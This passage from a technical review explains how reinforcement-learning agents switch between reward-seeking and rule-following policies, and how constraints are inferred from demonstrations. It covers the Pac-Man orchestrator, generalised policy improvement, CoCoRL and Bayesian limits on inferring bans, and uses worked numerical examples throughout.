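### A coin toss per episode, or a choice per room

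Suppose an agent passes through two rooms. In room 1, $\pi_R$ earns 10 points and $\pi_C$ earns 4, and no action can break the rule. In room 2, $\pi_R$ earns 10 points by breaking the rule, and $\pi_C$ earns 6 without breaking it.

| Who acts | Total reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_R$ in both rooms | 20 | 1 |
| $\pi_C$ in both rooms | 10 | 0 |
| Coin toss before each episode | 15 on average | 0.5 on average |
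| $\pi_R$ in room 1, $\pi_C$ in room 2 | 16 | 0 |

The coin toss is an example of episode mixing, in which the agent chooses one policy at random and keeps it for the whole episode. If it chooses $\pi_R$ with probability $p$, then

$$J(\text{mix}) = p\,J(\pi_R) + (1-p)\,J(\pi_C),$$

and this holds for violations as well as for reward. Episode mixing can therefore never beat the better of the two policies on either count. To average 16 points it would have to choose $\pi_R$ in 60% of episodes, at 0.6 violations each. The same formula makes episode mixing predictable, because two policies that each keep an average limit still keep it when mixed this way.

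The last row shows step switching, which chooses a policy at each step based on the state. It earns 60% more than $\pi_C$ and breaks no rule. Noothigattu and colleagues contrast their orchestrator with an earlier system by Laroche and Féraud, which chose a policy for each episode without considering the state. Such a system can learn which policy is better overall, but it could never earn the 16 points.

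The gain comes from matching the policy to the room, not from switching more often. An agent that tossed a coin before each room to choose its policy would, on average, score 7 points in room 1 and 8 in room 2, which is 15 again, with half a violation. Matching helps only if each policy is the better one in some room and the agent can tell the rooms apart. The example also assumes that the agent's actions in room 1 don't affect room 2.

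### A guarantee for reward

A theorem by Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, explains when such gains are safe to expect. They call the method generalised policy improvement. Let $Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi_i$ ever after. The agent computes this for every available action and every policy on its list, and takes the action with the highest value anywhere:

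$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a).$$

If the values are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every policy on the list, from every state:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) \ge \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a).$$

To see why, suppose the agent takes the highest-valued action and then follows the policy that gave it that value from then on. It does at least as well as it would by following any single policy from the start. Now suppose it waits one more step before committing to a policy, and chooses that step's action by the same rule. This can't make things worse, because it can still follow the same policy as before. Postponing the commitment forever gives $\pi$.

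Barreto and colleagues add that the new policy is strictly better than every policy on the list if none of them is best in every state. It may also take actions that none of them would take. If room 2 offered a third course worth 8 points without a violation, this method could find it, whereas the Pac-Man orchestrator could only do what $\pi_R$ or $\pi_C$ would do.

They tested the idea on an agent that crossed four rooms, picking up objects whose values changed from task to task and were sometimes negative. The agent clearly outperformed ordinary Q-learning and a method that chose an old policy to reuse at the start of each episode. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of switching, since the agent also represented values differently from both.

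The theorem needs one reward on which to evaluate every policy. It also needs good values for actions that a policy would never take itself. If the estimates are off by up to $\epsilon$, the guarantee weakens to

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) \ge \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the penalty is 10 points, which equals the difference between $\pi_R$ and $\pi_C$ in the two rooms. Barreto and colleagues warn that taking a maximum makes this worse in practice, because the agent may choose an action based on an overestimated value.

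A mixed policy that beats both of the original policies can still fall well short of the best possible one. A second theorem in the same paper bounds this shortfall, but the bound grows with the distance between the new reward and the rewards the old policies were trained on. With the Pac-Man weights, $\lambda = 0.4$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is more than 10,000 points, in a game whose maximum score is 2170.

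### Why the guarantee doesn't cover constraints

On task reward alone, $\pi_R$ is better in both rooms, so generalised policy improvement would use it throughout and break the rule. To prevent this, the designer has to add the constraint to the shared reward as a penalty, and the resulting behaviour depends on the size of that penalty.

Suppose each room takes several moves, and an agent that changes policy partway through a room earns nothing there. A violation deducts 5 points. At the start, following $\pi_R$ to the end is worth $10 + 10 - 5 = 15$ and following $\pi_C$ is worth 10, so the agent begins with $\pi_R$. At the door of room 2, $\pi_R$ is worth 5 and $\pi_C$ is worth 6, so it switches. It finishes with 16 points, compared with 15 for $\pi_R$ alone and 10 for $\pi_C$ alone.

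If the penalty for a violation is only 3 points, $\pi_R$ is worth 7 in room 2, so the agent breaks the rule there. The guarantee still holds, since the agent's penalised total of 17 matches that of $\pi_R$. If the penalty is 50 points, $\pi_R$ is worth $-30$ at the start, because its value includes the violation in room 2. The agent then plays $\pi_C$ in both rooms and earns 10. The guarantee holds again, but mixing no longer brings any gain. In this example, the method finds the good blend only if the penalty is between 4 and 10 points.

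A constraint is supposed to hold however much reward the agent loses by obeying it, so a designer who took it seriously would choose the large penalty. With that penalty, generalised policy improvement would be too cautious, because it evaluates $\pi_R$ as if the agent would follow it forever, although the agent can switch policies at the next door.

Evaluating reward and violations separately doesn't solve this. The theorem applies to each measure, so it guarantees one policy that earns at least as much as both $\pi_R$ and $\pi_C$, and another that commits no more violations than either. In room 2 these are different policies, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a single policy does both.

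A designer can at least try many penalties cheaply. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, Barreto and colleagues store the expected total of each feature from each state and action, which they call successor features:

$$Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot w.$$

Changing the penalty changes only $w$, so the agent can re-evaluate its policies without retraining them. This would have worked in Pac-Man, where the game's reward and the learned constraint reward are weighted sums of the same four events, apart from the negative reward for each step. Successor features are convenient, but *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) points out that the theorem holds without them.

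### Counting two futures at once

The Pac-Man orchestrator has the opposite flaw. Its training target includes the step's own rewards, $r^C$ and $r^R$, and the long-run values $V^C$ and $V^R$, weighted by $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. Each long-run value assumes that a different policy is in control from then on, and both assumptions can't hold. The target therefore gives the agent credit both for the points it would earn by continuing greedily and for the violations it would avoid by continuing carefully.

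This optimism does no harm in the two rooms. If the learned constraint reward counted only violations and the weights were equal, the orchestrator would use $\pi_R$ in room 1 and $\pi_C$ in room 2 for any penalty above 4 points. Because $V^R$ leaves out the penalty, the violation that $\pi_R$ would commit later does not stop the orchestrator from using it in room 1.

But suppose the agent must choose between two doors. Door A leads to 10 points that it can get only by committing a violation, which carries a penalty of 20. Door B leads to 6 points that it can get without one. $\pi_R$ chooses A and $\pi_C$ chooses B. Still with equal weights, the orchestrator's target gives A a value of $10 + 0$, because $\pi_R$ would collect the points and $\pi_C$ would commit no violation. B has a value of $6 + 0$, so the agent goes through A. Taking the points there would mean a net loss of 10, so the agent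 switches to $\pi_C$ and doesn't take them. It ends with 0 points, whereas $\pi_C$ alone would have earned 6.

In Pac-Man, likewise, $\pi_R$ may chase a capsule for the sake of ghosts that $\pi_C$ then leaves uneaten.

The relation between the two methods is simple to write down. For any policy $\pi$, let $V^\lambda_\pi = \lambda V^C_\pi + (1-\lambda)V^R_\pi$ be its value on the weighted sum of both rewards, and let $V^\lambda_*$ be the best value any policy can reach. If $\pi_C$ and $\pi_R$ are each optimal for their own reward, then

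$$\max_i V^\lambda_{\pi_i}(s) \;\le\; V^\lambda_*(s) \;\le\; \lambda V^C_{\pi_C}(s) + (1-\lambda) V^R_{\pi_R}(s).$$

Generalised policy improvement judges a state by the left side and the orchestrator judges it by the right. An agent could avoid both errors by learning the value of its own switching. Treat "let $\pi_R$ move" and "let $\pi_C$ move" as the two actions $k$ of a new decision problem, and learn

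$$W(s,k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda r^C + (1-\lambda) r^R + \gamma \max_{k'} W(s',k')\right].$$

In a problem small enough for a table, Q-learning will find the best switching rule this way. That rule is at least as good as either policy on the weighted sum, because always choosing $\pi_R$ and always choosing $\pi_C$ are both possible switching rules. An agent following it would collect the 16 points in the two rooms and go through door B. But the constraint is still only a penalty, and the agent has to relearn $W$ for each $\lambda$.

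### When switching breaks something that neither policy breaks

Suppose two policies can each steer a car safely past an obstacle, one to the left and the other to the right. The obstacle is five steps ahead, each step moves the car one metre sideways, and the car must be at least three metres from the centre line to pass. An agent that alternates between the two policies ends up one metre from the centre and hits the obstacle. If it tosses a coin at every step to choose a policy, it crashes 62.5% of the time. Averaging the two steering commands is worse still, because the car drives straight into the obstacle. Episode mixing, which tosses the coin once at the start and follows the chosen policy throughout, is safer here because it never causes a crash.

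An agent with accurate values would also be safe. It might switch direction during the first two steps, but with three steps left, it can clear the obstacle only by making all three moves in the same direction. After the first move, its values show that changing direction would cause a crash. The danger is greater for an agent that can't see which route it has begun. The Pac-Man orchestrator used only one distance, and the distance to an obstacle can be the same on either route.

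In the other kind of failure, the reward policy leads the agent into a state where the constraint policy can no longer avoid a violation. Suppose $\pi_R$ drives at 110 km/h on an empty road, and the orchestrator hands over to $\pi_C$ when stationary traffic appears 40 metres ahead. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h but 67 metres from 110, so every action now ends in a collision. No violation was possible while $\pi_R$ was in control, so a check for immediate violations would have passed. Pac-Man trapped between two scared ghosts is in the same position.

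$\pi_C$ may also handle such states badly even when recovery is possible. The demonstrators never drove at 110 km/h, so their recordings don't show how to slow down from that speed. Accurate values for $\pi_C$ would let the agent detect the danger in time, but to learn them it needs experience of the situations the constraint is meant to prevent.

These failures matter for the creativity claim. If the parts of a task don't affect one another, the best schedule uses the better policy for each part, and a person could work that out as easily as a machine. A machine's advantage should be largest when early choices change what is possible later, because there are then too many combinations for a person to compare. But switching between separately trained policies is also most likely to go wrong in those tasks.

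### An orchestrator modelled on human choice

Glazier and colleagues, including Rossi and Mattei from the 2018 group, built an orchestrator meant to copy human trade-offs, including the flaws in them. Their agent uses demonstrations to infer a penalty for each kind of forbidden step. It then computes one policy for the world without penalties ($\pi_n$) and another for the world with them ($\pi_c$). Unlike the Pac-Man $\pi_C$, $\pi_c$ is trained on the full task reward as well as the penalties.

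They compared three ways of combining the two policies. The greedy method takes the action with the highest value under either policy, $\max\{q_c(s,a),\, q_n(s,a)\}$. The generalised policy improvement theorem doesn't apply here, despite the resemblance, because the two values come from different rewards. If the penalties are never negative, removing them never lowers an action's value, so $q_n$ is always at least as large as $q_c$ and the greedy method ignores the constraints.

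The weighted average gives each action the probability

$$p(a) = w_n\,p_n(a) + w_c\,p_c(a), \qquad w_n + w_c = 1,$$

where $p_n$ and $p_c$ favour actions with higher values under each policy. This amounts to tossing a weighted coin at every step.

The third method uses multi-alternative decision field theory (MDFT), a psychological model of how people deliberate. At each moment, the model evaluates actions on either the goal or the constraints, chosen at random in proportion to their weights. It compares each action with the average of the others on that consideration and adds the difference to a running preference for the action. Similar actions lower each other's preferences. When deliberation ends, the action with the highest preference is chosen.

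MDFT can reproduce patterns of choice that a weighted average can't. Suppose $p_n$ gives three actions probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and $p_c$ gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. People tend to choose the middle action as a compromise. Any weighted average gives it a probability of exactly 1/3 and gives at least one other action 1/3 or more, so it can never be the single most likely action. MDFT with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 makes it the most likely. Whether this is desirable depends on the actions. If they were steering left, going straight and steering right, with an obstacle ahead, the compromise would be the worst choice.

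Glazier and colleagues tested the orchestrators in 100 random grids of 81 squares. The agent lost 4 points for each ordinary step and 50 for breaking a constraint, and gained 10 for reaching the goal. One action in ten failed and produced a random move. The agent learned from 200 demonstrations per grid, and the group varied the weights from one extreme to the other in steps of 0.1. MDFT produced shorter paths than the weighted average, with smaller penalties and fewer violations. Its routes also resembled the demonstrations more closely, especially when the constraints had a large weight. The group thinks this is because averaging dilutes the constraints, while MDFT devotes most of its deliberation to them.

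A simpler explanation is that MDFT acts less randomly. When all the weight is on the constraints, MDFT always takes the action that $\pi_c$ values most, while the weighted average samples actions from $p_c$. Neither method mixes policies at that weight, so any advantage MDFT has there must come from reduced randomness. This could also explain part of its advantage at other weights, since sampling a new action at every step can make an agent switch back and forth between two routes.

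The experiment also had no human behaviour to reproduce, because the demonstrations came from a program that computed the optimal route in the true constrained world. The group left tests with people for later. The experiment could not show that a mixture beats both policies either. $\pi_c$ already makes the best trade-off between the task reward and the inferred penalties, so if those penalties are right, adding $\pi_n$ can only lower the total.

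### Orchestrating ethical theories

*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) proposes extending the design to policies based on different ethical theories. A "deontic guard" first removes any action that breaks a non-negotiable rule. A router then uses the context to choose between a virtue policy, which keeps to stable traits such as honesty, and a utilitarian policy, which pursues the best outcome. There is also a safe fallback. The paper suggests that the router could learn when to switch by interacting with other agents, in training that rewards long-term cooperation and a consistent reputation.

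The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments. Its guard improves on a penalty because it blocks forbidden actions however much reward they would earn. But a guard that checks one action at a time would still let the car reach 110 km/h before the bend, and by then even a safe fallback would have no safe action available.

Choosing between the two policies is also harder than in Pac-Man. Ghasemi and Crowley observe that moral theories usually have no common scale, so adding up their scores gives results that depend on arbitrary choices of unit. This means there is no shared reward, and generalised policy improvement can't guarantee anything. Training the router on cooperation supplies a shared reward, but the router then selects policies for cooperation rather than for virtue or utility. Ghasemi and Crowley leave open whether reinforcement learning can avoid reducing ethics to a single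 number.

Ghasemi and Crowley define a virtue as a disposition that persists when incentives, partners or circumstances change. An agent that is honest only when its router selects the virtue policy doesn't have that disposition, however honest the policy is. The router would have to keep selecting that policy when incentives change. Ghasemi and Crowley propose testing this by reversing the agent's incentives and swapping its partners.

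## How far can an agent go while provably keeping the demonstrated constraints?

Constraint inference is meant to recover the demonstrated limits, rather than a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh. An agent's freedom within those limits depends on what its designer is willing to assume.

### The fewest prohibitions that explain the behaviour

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the learner knows the reward and how the environment works, but not what is forbidden. The demonstrators tend to choose runs that earn more, though not always the best one. If $C$ is the set of forbidden states and actions, a run $\xi$ that avoids $C$ has probability

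$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi' \text{ avoids } C} e^{R(\xi')},$$

where $R(\xi)$ is the run's total reward. A run that enters $C$ has probability zero. Each new prohibition removes runs from the sum $Z(C)$ and so makes the remaining runs more probable. The likeliest prohibitions are the ones that rule out as much of the expected behaviour as possible without ruling out anything the demonstrators did.

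Take a grid of three by three cells. The agent starts in the middle of the left column, the goal is in the middle of the right column, and each step costs a point. Walls separate the cells of the middle column from one another. The agent can go straight across in two steps, or take four steps along the top or bottom row. If we ignore runs that double back, the learner expects the following:

| Forbidden cells | Straight across | Top row | Bottom row |
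|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 11% | 11% |
| Centre | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Centre and bottom middle | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Suppose the only demonstration goes along the top. Banning the centre cell raises the demonstration's probability from 11% to 50%, which is good evidence for the ban. Banning the bottom row as well raises it to 100%, even though the demonstrator may just have had to pick one of two equal detours. Choosing constraints by likelihood alone therefore always favours banning everything that nobody demonstrated.

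Scobee and Sastry therefore add prohibitions one at a time, starting with the one that explains the most, and stop when the next would improve the fit by less than a threshold. They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and chose a threshold of 0.1. In the small grid, banning the bottom row improves the fit by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so the method would still wrongly add that ban. A second demonstration along the bottom would prevent this.

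In their own test, on a nine-by-nine grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden cells. It missed a ban on one diagonal move, because no sensible agent would have made that move anyway. They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. Having learned the walkers' reward from walks without the obstacle, the algorithm inferred an obstacle in the right area but also forbade three cells that were free.

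The method cannot learn a rule that any demonstration breaks. If the Pac-Man demonstrator had eaten a single ghost during one of its random moves, the learner could not have inferred a ban on eating ghosts. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) relax this limit in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* by learning a penalty for each state, action and feature instead of a ban. They also object that the Pac-Man orchestrator gives no way to extract its constraints or transfer them to another domain.

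Penalties transfer less reliably than bans, as an example from Liu and colleagues shows. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a shortcut earns 10 points and a detour earns 9, and demonstrators always take the detour. Either a ban on the shortcut or a penalty of 1.5 would explain this. If the detour later earns only 8, an agent with the ban still takes the detour, but an agent with the penalty values the shortcut at 8.5 and takes it.

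### Two bridges and half the lorries

All of this depends on knowing what the demonstrators wanted. Drivers at a crossroads have different destinations and preferred speeds, but they share rules about keeping their distance. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) set out to infer the shared rules without knowing anyone's reward.

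The group proved that the reward inferred by ordinary IRL can make unsafe policies optimal, so an agent can't rely on that reward to include the rules. Their counterexample has one state and two actions, like a firm sending lorries over two bridges. Each bridge may carry at most half of the lorries on average, and the firm chooses a bridge for each lorry without looking at earlier choices. The only policy that keeps both limits is to choose each bridge with equal probability.

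For this policy to be optimal, IRL has to give both bridges the same reward. But then sending every lorry over the first bridge earns just as much, so it is also optimal, even though it breaks the limit. This happens because a constrained Markov decision process may have only randomised solutions, while an ordinary one always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses at random. Whatever reward IRL infers, some deterministic policy will be optimal under it, and in this example every deterministic policy is unsafe.

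The example works only if the constraint's limit is above zero. When the limit is zero (a hard constraint), the agent can rule out the forbidden actions, and some deterministic policy is again optimal.

A shared penalty doesn't always work either, even if the learner knows every demonstrator's reward. Suppose a second firm has to obey the same limits but earns an extra point for each lorry on the second bridge. Equal mixing is optimal for the first firm only if the penalty is the same on both bridges, and for the second firm only if it is one point higher on the second bridge, so no single penalty works for both.

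### Averages of safe policies are safe

Lindner and colleagues instead propose CoCoRL, which does not learn a reward. It assumes that each cost is a weighted sum of known features, $c_j = v_j \cdot \phi$, with unknown weights $v_j$. A policy's total cost then depends only on its feature expectations, $J_{c_j}(\pi) = v_j \cdot \mu(\pi)$.

Let $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$ be the demonstrators' policies, all of them safe. Consider a policy $\pi$ whose feature expectations are a weighted average of theirs:

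$$\mu(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i\, \mu(\pi_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i = 1.$$

Its costs are the same weighted average of the demonstrators' costs, so they stay under every ceiling:

$$J_{c_j}(\pi) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, J_{c_j}(\pi_i) \le \sum_i \lambda_i\, d_j = d_j.$$

The learner doesn't need to know the weights, the ceilings or even how many constraints there are. If we plot each demonstrator as a point in feature space, the possible averages form the convex hull of the points, which is a line segment for two demonstrators and a triangle for three. Choosing one demonstrator at random for each episode always gives a policy in the hull. A policy in the hull can also act quite differently from all the demonstrators at particular steps, as long as its feature totals are an average of theirs.

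Each flat side of the hull is a linear limit on the features. A designer can pass these limits, along with any new reward, to a standard algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) applies this geometry to a language model, using linear limits on its internal features to control its output without retraining it.

The guarantee requires demonstrators to be safe, but they don't have to be good at the task. Because it limits averages, single episodes can still exceed a ceiling. However, if costs are never negative and no demonstrator ever incurs one, no policy in the hull does either.

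The learner must estimate each demonstrator's totals from recordings. Suppose each cost lies between 0 and 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, so totals lie between 0 and 10. With 200 demonstrators and four constraints, a standard inequality requires about 1,940 recordings of each demonstrator for us to be 95% sure that no policy in the hull exceeds a ceiling by more than 0.5. The paper's formula gives about 770 for four features, but its proof leaves out a square. Lindner and colleagues also describe a smaller hull that allows for the uncertainty, but it can be empty if there are too few recordings.

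Without further assumptions, no method can certify a policy outside the hull. The sides of the hull might be the true constraints, in which case every demonstrator keeps them and any policy outside the hull breaks at least one. The recordings would look the same as they do now, so they cannot rule this out.

### The best score is at a corner

Now suppose that the agent's reward is a weighted sum of the same features, $r = w \cdot \phi$. For any policy in the hull,

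$$J_r(\pi) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, J_r(\pi_i) \le \max_i J_r(\pi_i),$$

because an average cannot exceed its largest member. Geometrically, a linear function on a flat-sided shape reaches its maximum at a corner, and every corner of the hull is a demonstrator. Within the certified set, no policy earns more than the best demonstrator. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that with linear rewards, and with the task and environment unchanged, their method returns the same policies as picking whichever demonstrator scores best.

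The driving example shows what the agent gives up by doing this. Suppose the careful instructor has a colleague who drives faster, and both stay within a limit of 0.1 incidents of close following per journey. The reward is $-1$ per minute.

| Driver | Minutes | Incidents | Reward | In the hull? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful instructor | 30 | 0 | −30 | Yes, a corner |
| Brisk instructor | 24 | 0.1 | −24 | Yes, a corner |
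| Equal mixture of the two | 27 | 0.05 | −27 | Yes |
| Fast, smooth driver | 22 | 0 | −22 | No |

The fast, smooth driver is quicker than both instructors and never follows too closely. He is still outside the hull because the learner can't rule out a constraint that both instructors satisfy and he breaks, such as a speed limit that means no journey may take less than 24 minutes.

This is a serious problem for the creativity claim. Safe blends that beat every demonstration may exist, but if the reward is linear in the hull's features, none of them can be proven safe from the demonstrations alone.

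The group also proved that CoCoRL approaches the best safe policy as demonstrations accumulate. The proof assumes that the demonstrators' rewards and the agent's come from the same distribution and are linear in the features. It also assumes that each demonstrator is optimal for their own reward. In view of the corner result, the agent gets there only because some demonstrator already had. If the true safe set has $N$ corners, the chance of falling short is at most $\delta$ after

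$$k \ge \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-\delta/N)}$$

demonstrations. For ten corners and a 10% chance, that is 459. A second theorem covers demonstrators who only lean towards better policies, but its bound can be enormous. With four features, ten corners, a discount factor of 0.9 and a rationality parameter of 1, it exceeds $10^{18}$ demonstrations. The theory therefore promises little about performance when demonstrators are poor at the task, although the safety guarantee still holds.

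If the demonstrators are optimal, the learner can also identify some policies as certainly unsafe. The brisk instructor gave up some distance to save time. If he preferred (24, 0.1) to (30, 0), and his reward is linear, he would have liked (18, 0.2) even better, because it goes further in the same direction. He didn't choose it, so if it was possible, it must have been forbidden. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) provides a similar guarantee for demonstrators who fall short of optimal by at most a known amount, by recovering a region that is certain to lie inside the true forbidden one. The 22-minute drive is neither certainly safe nor certainly unsafe, and an agent has to look for improvements among policies like it.

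### Grids and a crossroads

Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with several forms of IRL and with an idealised imitator that stored the demonstrators' exact policies and used whichever scored best on each new reward.

The first tests used random 10-by-10 grids with 20 rewarding cells, 10 restricted cells and four constraints on how often the agent could visit the restricted cells. Over 100 random seeds, CoCoRL always satisfied the constraints and approached the best safe score as it received more demonstrations. None of the IRL methods learned safe policies, not even one that was given the demonstrators' true rewards.

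The imitator scored exactly the same as CoCoRL, even after the group moved the rewarding cells. This follows from the corner result. The features in the grids were the frequencies of each state and action, and every reward is linear in those frequencies, so CoCoRL could not improve on the best demonstrator.

The two methods gave different results when the researchers changed how movement worked. The demonstrators had acted in grids where a fifth of moves were random, while in the test grids every move went as intended. The imitator's copied actions therefore produced different totals, some of them over the limits. CoCoRL had retained the limits on the totals and planned a new policy within them. Even so, it could not earn more than the best demonstrator would have earned on the same reward in the old grid.

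The second set of tests used a simulated crossroads with other traffic. The demonstrations came from driving programs that the group had optimised for different destinations and different preferences for speed and heading. Four limits applied to speeding, driving too close, collisions and leaving the road. "Safe" here means within those limits, which allowed collisions in up to 5% of steps.

With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL earned high rewards and kept within the limits. IRL usually avoided crashes, because crashes also lowered its reward, but it ignored speed limits and safe distances when they conflicted with earning reward. CoCoRL kept within the limits partly because the car stopped before the junction, earning nothing, whenever the optimiser found no policy inside the hull. The researchers checked that every policy it did find inside the hull was safe. The guarantee doesn't cover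 the search for a policy. During the search, the optimiser tries candidates that may break the limits, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a road.

In one test, the demonstrators only turned left or right, but the agent was rewarded for driving straight. CoCoRL learned to drive straight safely. The imitator could only turn, and scored much worse. In another test, the group replaced cautious surrounding traffic with aggressive drivers. The imitator's policies became unsafe, while CoCoRL's stayed safe.

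### Why the car could drive straight on

This happened even though the corner result seems to rule it out. If no demonstrator drove straight on, no average of demonstrators does either. The explanation is in the paper's appendix.

The simulator described driving with nine features. Three recorded which exit the car had reached, two recorded its speed and heading, and four recorded speeding, driving too close, collisions and leaving the road. The group built the hull from only the last four. A reward for driving straight on is not a weighted sum of those four, so the corner result doesn't apply. The agent could take any exit, as long as its totals for the four unsafe events were a weighted average of the demonstrators' totals.

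With all nine features, the test would have failed. Every demonstrator had a total of zero for driving straight on, so every point in the hull would also have had zero, however many turns the group recorded. Lindner and colleagues say the method also works with all nine features if the demonstrations are more numerous and more diverse, but here those demonstrations would have to include somebody driving straight on.

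The designers therefore supplied the information that gave the car more freedom. By leaving the exits out of the hull, they declared that no constraint depends on which exit a car takes. The same step would allow the fast, smooth drive. If the designer builds the hull from incidents alone, it covers everything from 0 to 0.1, so it includes the 22-minute drive. The agent can then beat both instructors and still provably keep the constraint. But if there is also a speed limit, the agent will break it, because the proof covers only constraints on the features in the hull.

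In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) criticise CoCoRL for making the learner replay what experts have already done. The criticism is fair for the grids, where the features recorded everything, but too harsh for the crossroads.

CoCoRL lets an agent pursue aims that the demonstrators never had, within limits that they all kept. The crossroads tests don't show that it can do the demonstrators' own task better than they did. The agent was free to try to do so, since the hull also left out speed and heading, but the imitator scored higher than CoCoRL on the original tasks. The researchers attribute this to the imitator copying the demonstrations perfectly, without needing optimisation.

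### Buying more room with assumptions

Kim and colleagues give the learner two things that CoCoRL does without, the task's reward and a set $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate costs that includes the true one. Their learner solves

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le J_c(\pi_E) \quad \text{for every } c \in \mathcal{F}.$$

The demonstrator's policy meets all of these conditions, so the best solution earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator. The true cost is in $\mathcal{F}$, so the solution is also at least as safe. Neither guarantee requires the demonstrator to be optimal.

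The algorithm works in rounds. In each round, it picks a cost on which the policies learned so far do worse than the demonstrator, then trains a new policy to earn as much reward as it can while keeping that cost no higher than the demonstrator's. Kim and colleagues proved that at least one round produces a policy that earns no less reward than the demonstrator and exceeds the demonstrator's true cost by at most a small amount, which shrinks with more rounds.

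They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot with a limit on its speed or position. When they added random noise to the demonstrator's actions, the learner got more reward than the demonstrator and was just as safe, although it did not recover the constraint exactly. The success is modest, because the demonstrator was a well-trained program that fell short because of the added noise, but this is the kind of result needed to support the 2018 argument.

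The choice of $\mathcal{F}$ matters in the same way as the choice of features. If it contains only incidents of close following, a learner trained on the careful instructor may take the 22-minute drive. If it also contains time spent above 60 km/h, the learner can't exceed 60, because the instructor never did. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains every possible cost, the learner has to match the demonstrator exactly, just as when it must allow for every possible reward.

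Knowing whether more or less of each feature is harmful would also enlarge CoCoRL's safe set. The hull limits features on both sides, so it excludes even a driver with fewer collisions than every demonstrator. A designer who is sure that more of any feature never makes a policy safer could accept any policy whose totals are no higher than those of some point in the hull. If more minutes and more incidents are both harmful, the 22-minute drive qualifies, because it has fewer of both than the brisk instructor's. Syed and Schapire's motorway learner relied on the same kind of knowledge. Getting the direction wrong is just as damaging here, for example if there is a speed limit, which would make short journeys the harmful ones.

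Another option is to limit how far the agent's behaviour may move from the demonstrator's, without specifying which differences matter. In *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025) maximise the task's reward within a set distance $\delta$ of the demonstrated behaviour. The results they rely on bound the changes in both cost and reward in terms of that distance, so a smaller $\delta$ also leaves less reward to gain. For hard constraints they set $\delta$ to zero, so the agent can only copy the demonstrator. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), they describe a later method that instead weighs caution against high-reward runs that may include unsafe steps.

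## How can a learner tell a forbidden action from one nobody showed?

Suppose the careful instructor regularly passes a side street that would save him five minutes, but never takes it. Constraint inference treats this as evidence that the street is off limits, because a driver who wanted to arrive sooner would otherwise have used it. The more time the street would save, the stronger the evidence. Scobee and Sastry's method and most of its successors work this way.

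Inferring that an action is forbidden because nobody showed it depends on demonstrators who look for reward and usually find it. The 2018 argument assumes that they don't. According to its reward claim, people who demonstrate constraints are poor at earning reward, and according to its creativity claim, they miss good ways of combining restraint with success. The instructor may have ignored the street because he wasn't trying to save time, or because he never noticed it. An agent could improve more on weaker demonstrators, but it can learn less from what they leave out.

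### Why more recordings may not help

Suppose the learner starts with a probability of 0.1 that the street is forbidden. Nobody ever takes a forbidden street, and an instructor who knows about a permitted shortcut skips it one time in ten. By Bayes' rule, after he has passed the street $n$ times without taking it, the probability that it is forbidden is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1^n}.$$

This is 0.53 after one pass and 0.92 after two.

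Now suppose he cares little about time and skips permitted shortcuts nine times in ten. A learner using that rate needs 42 passes to get above 0.9. If it wrongly uses a rate of one in ten, it reaches 0.92 after two passes, when the correct figure is 0.12.

An instructor who hasn't noticed the street is a harder problem. If there is an even chance of this, and he skips known shortcuts one time in ten as before, the probabilities change as follows:

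| Explanation | At the start | After 1 pass | After 2 passes | After many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 10% | 16.8% | 18.0% | 18.2% |
| Permitted, but he never noticed it | 45% | 75.6% | 81.2% | 81.8% |
| Permitted, and he noticed but skipped it | 45% | 7.6% | 0.8% | 0% |

Repetition rules out the last explanation but can't distinguish between the other two, because both predict that he will never take the street. However long the learner watches, the probability of a ban stays below $0.1/0.55 \approx 0.18$. For that probability to exceed 0.9, the learner would need to be almost 99% sure from the start that he had noticed the street.

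Constraint inference is therefore harder when demonstrators overlook options than when they care little about reward. More recordings can make up for a weak interest in reward, but more recordings of the same people may never be enough to make up for options they overlook.

Recordings of other people can help. If seven instructors each had an independent 50% chance of noticing the street, and all of them avoided it many times, the probability of a ban would rise to 0.93. But if they all learned the route from the same map, they may all have missed the street, and the limit of 0.18 would still apply.

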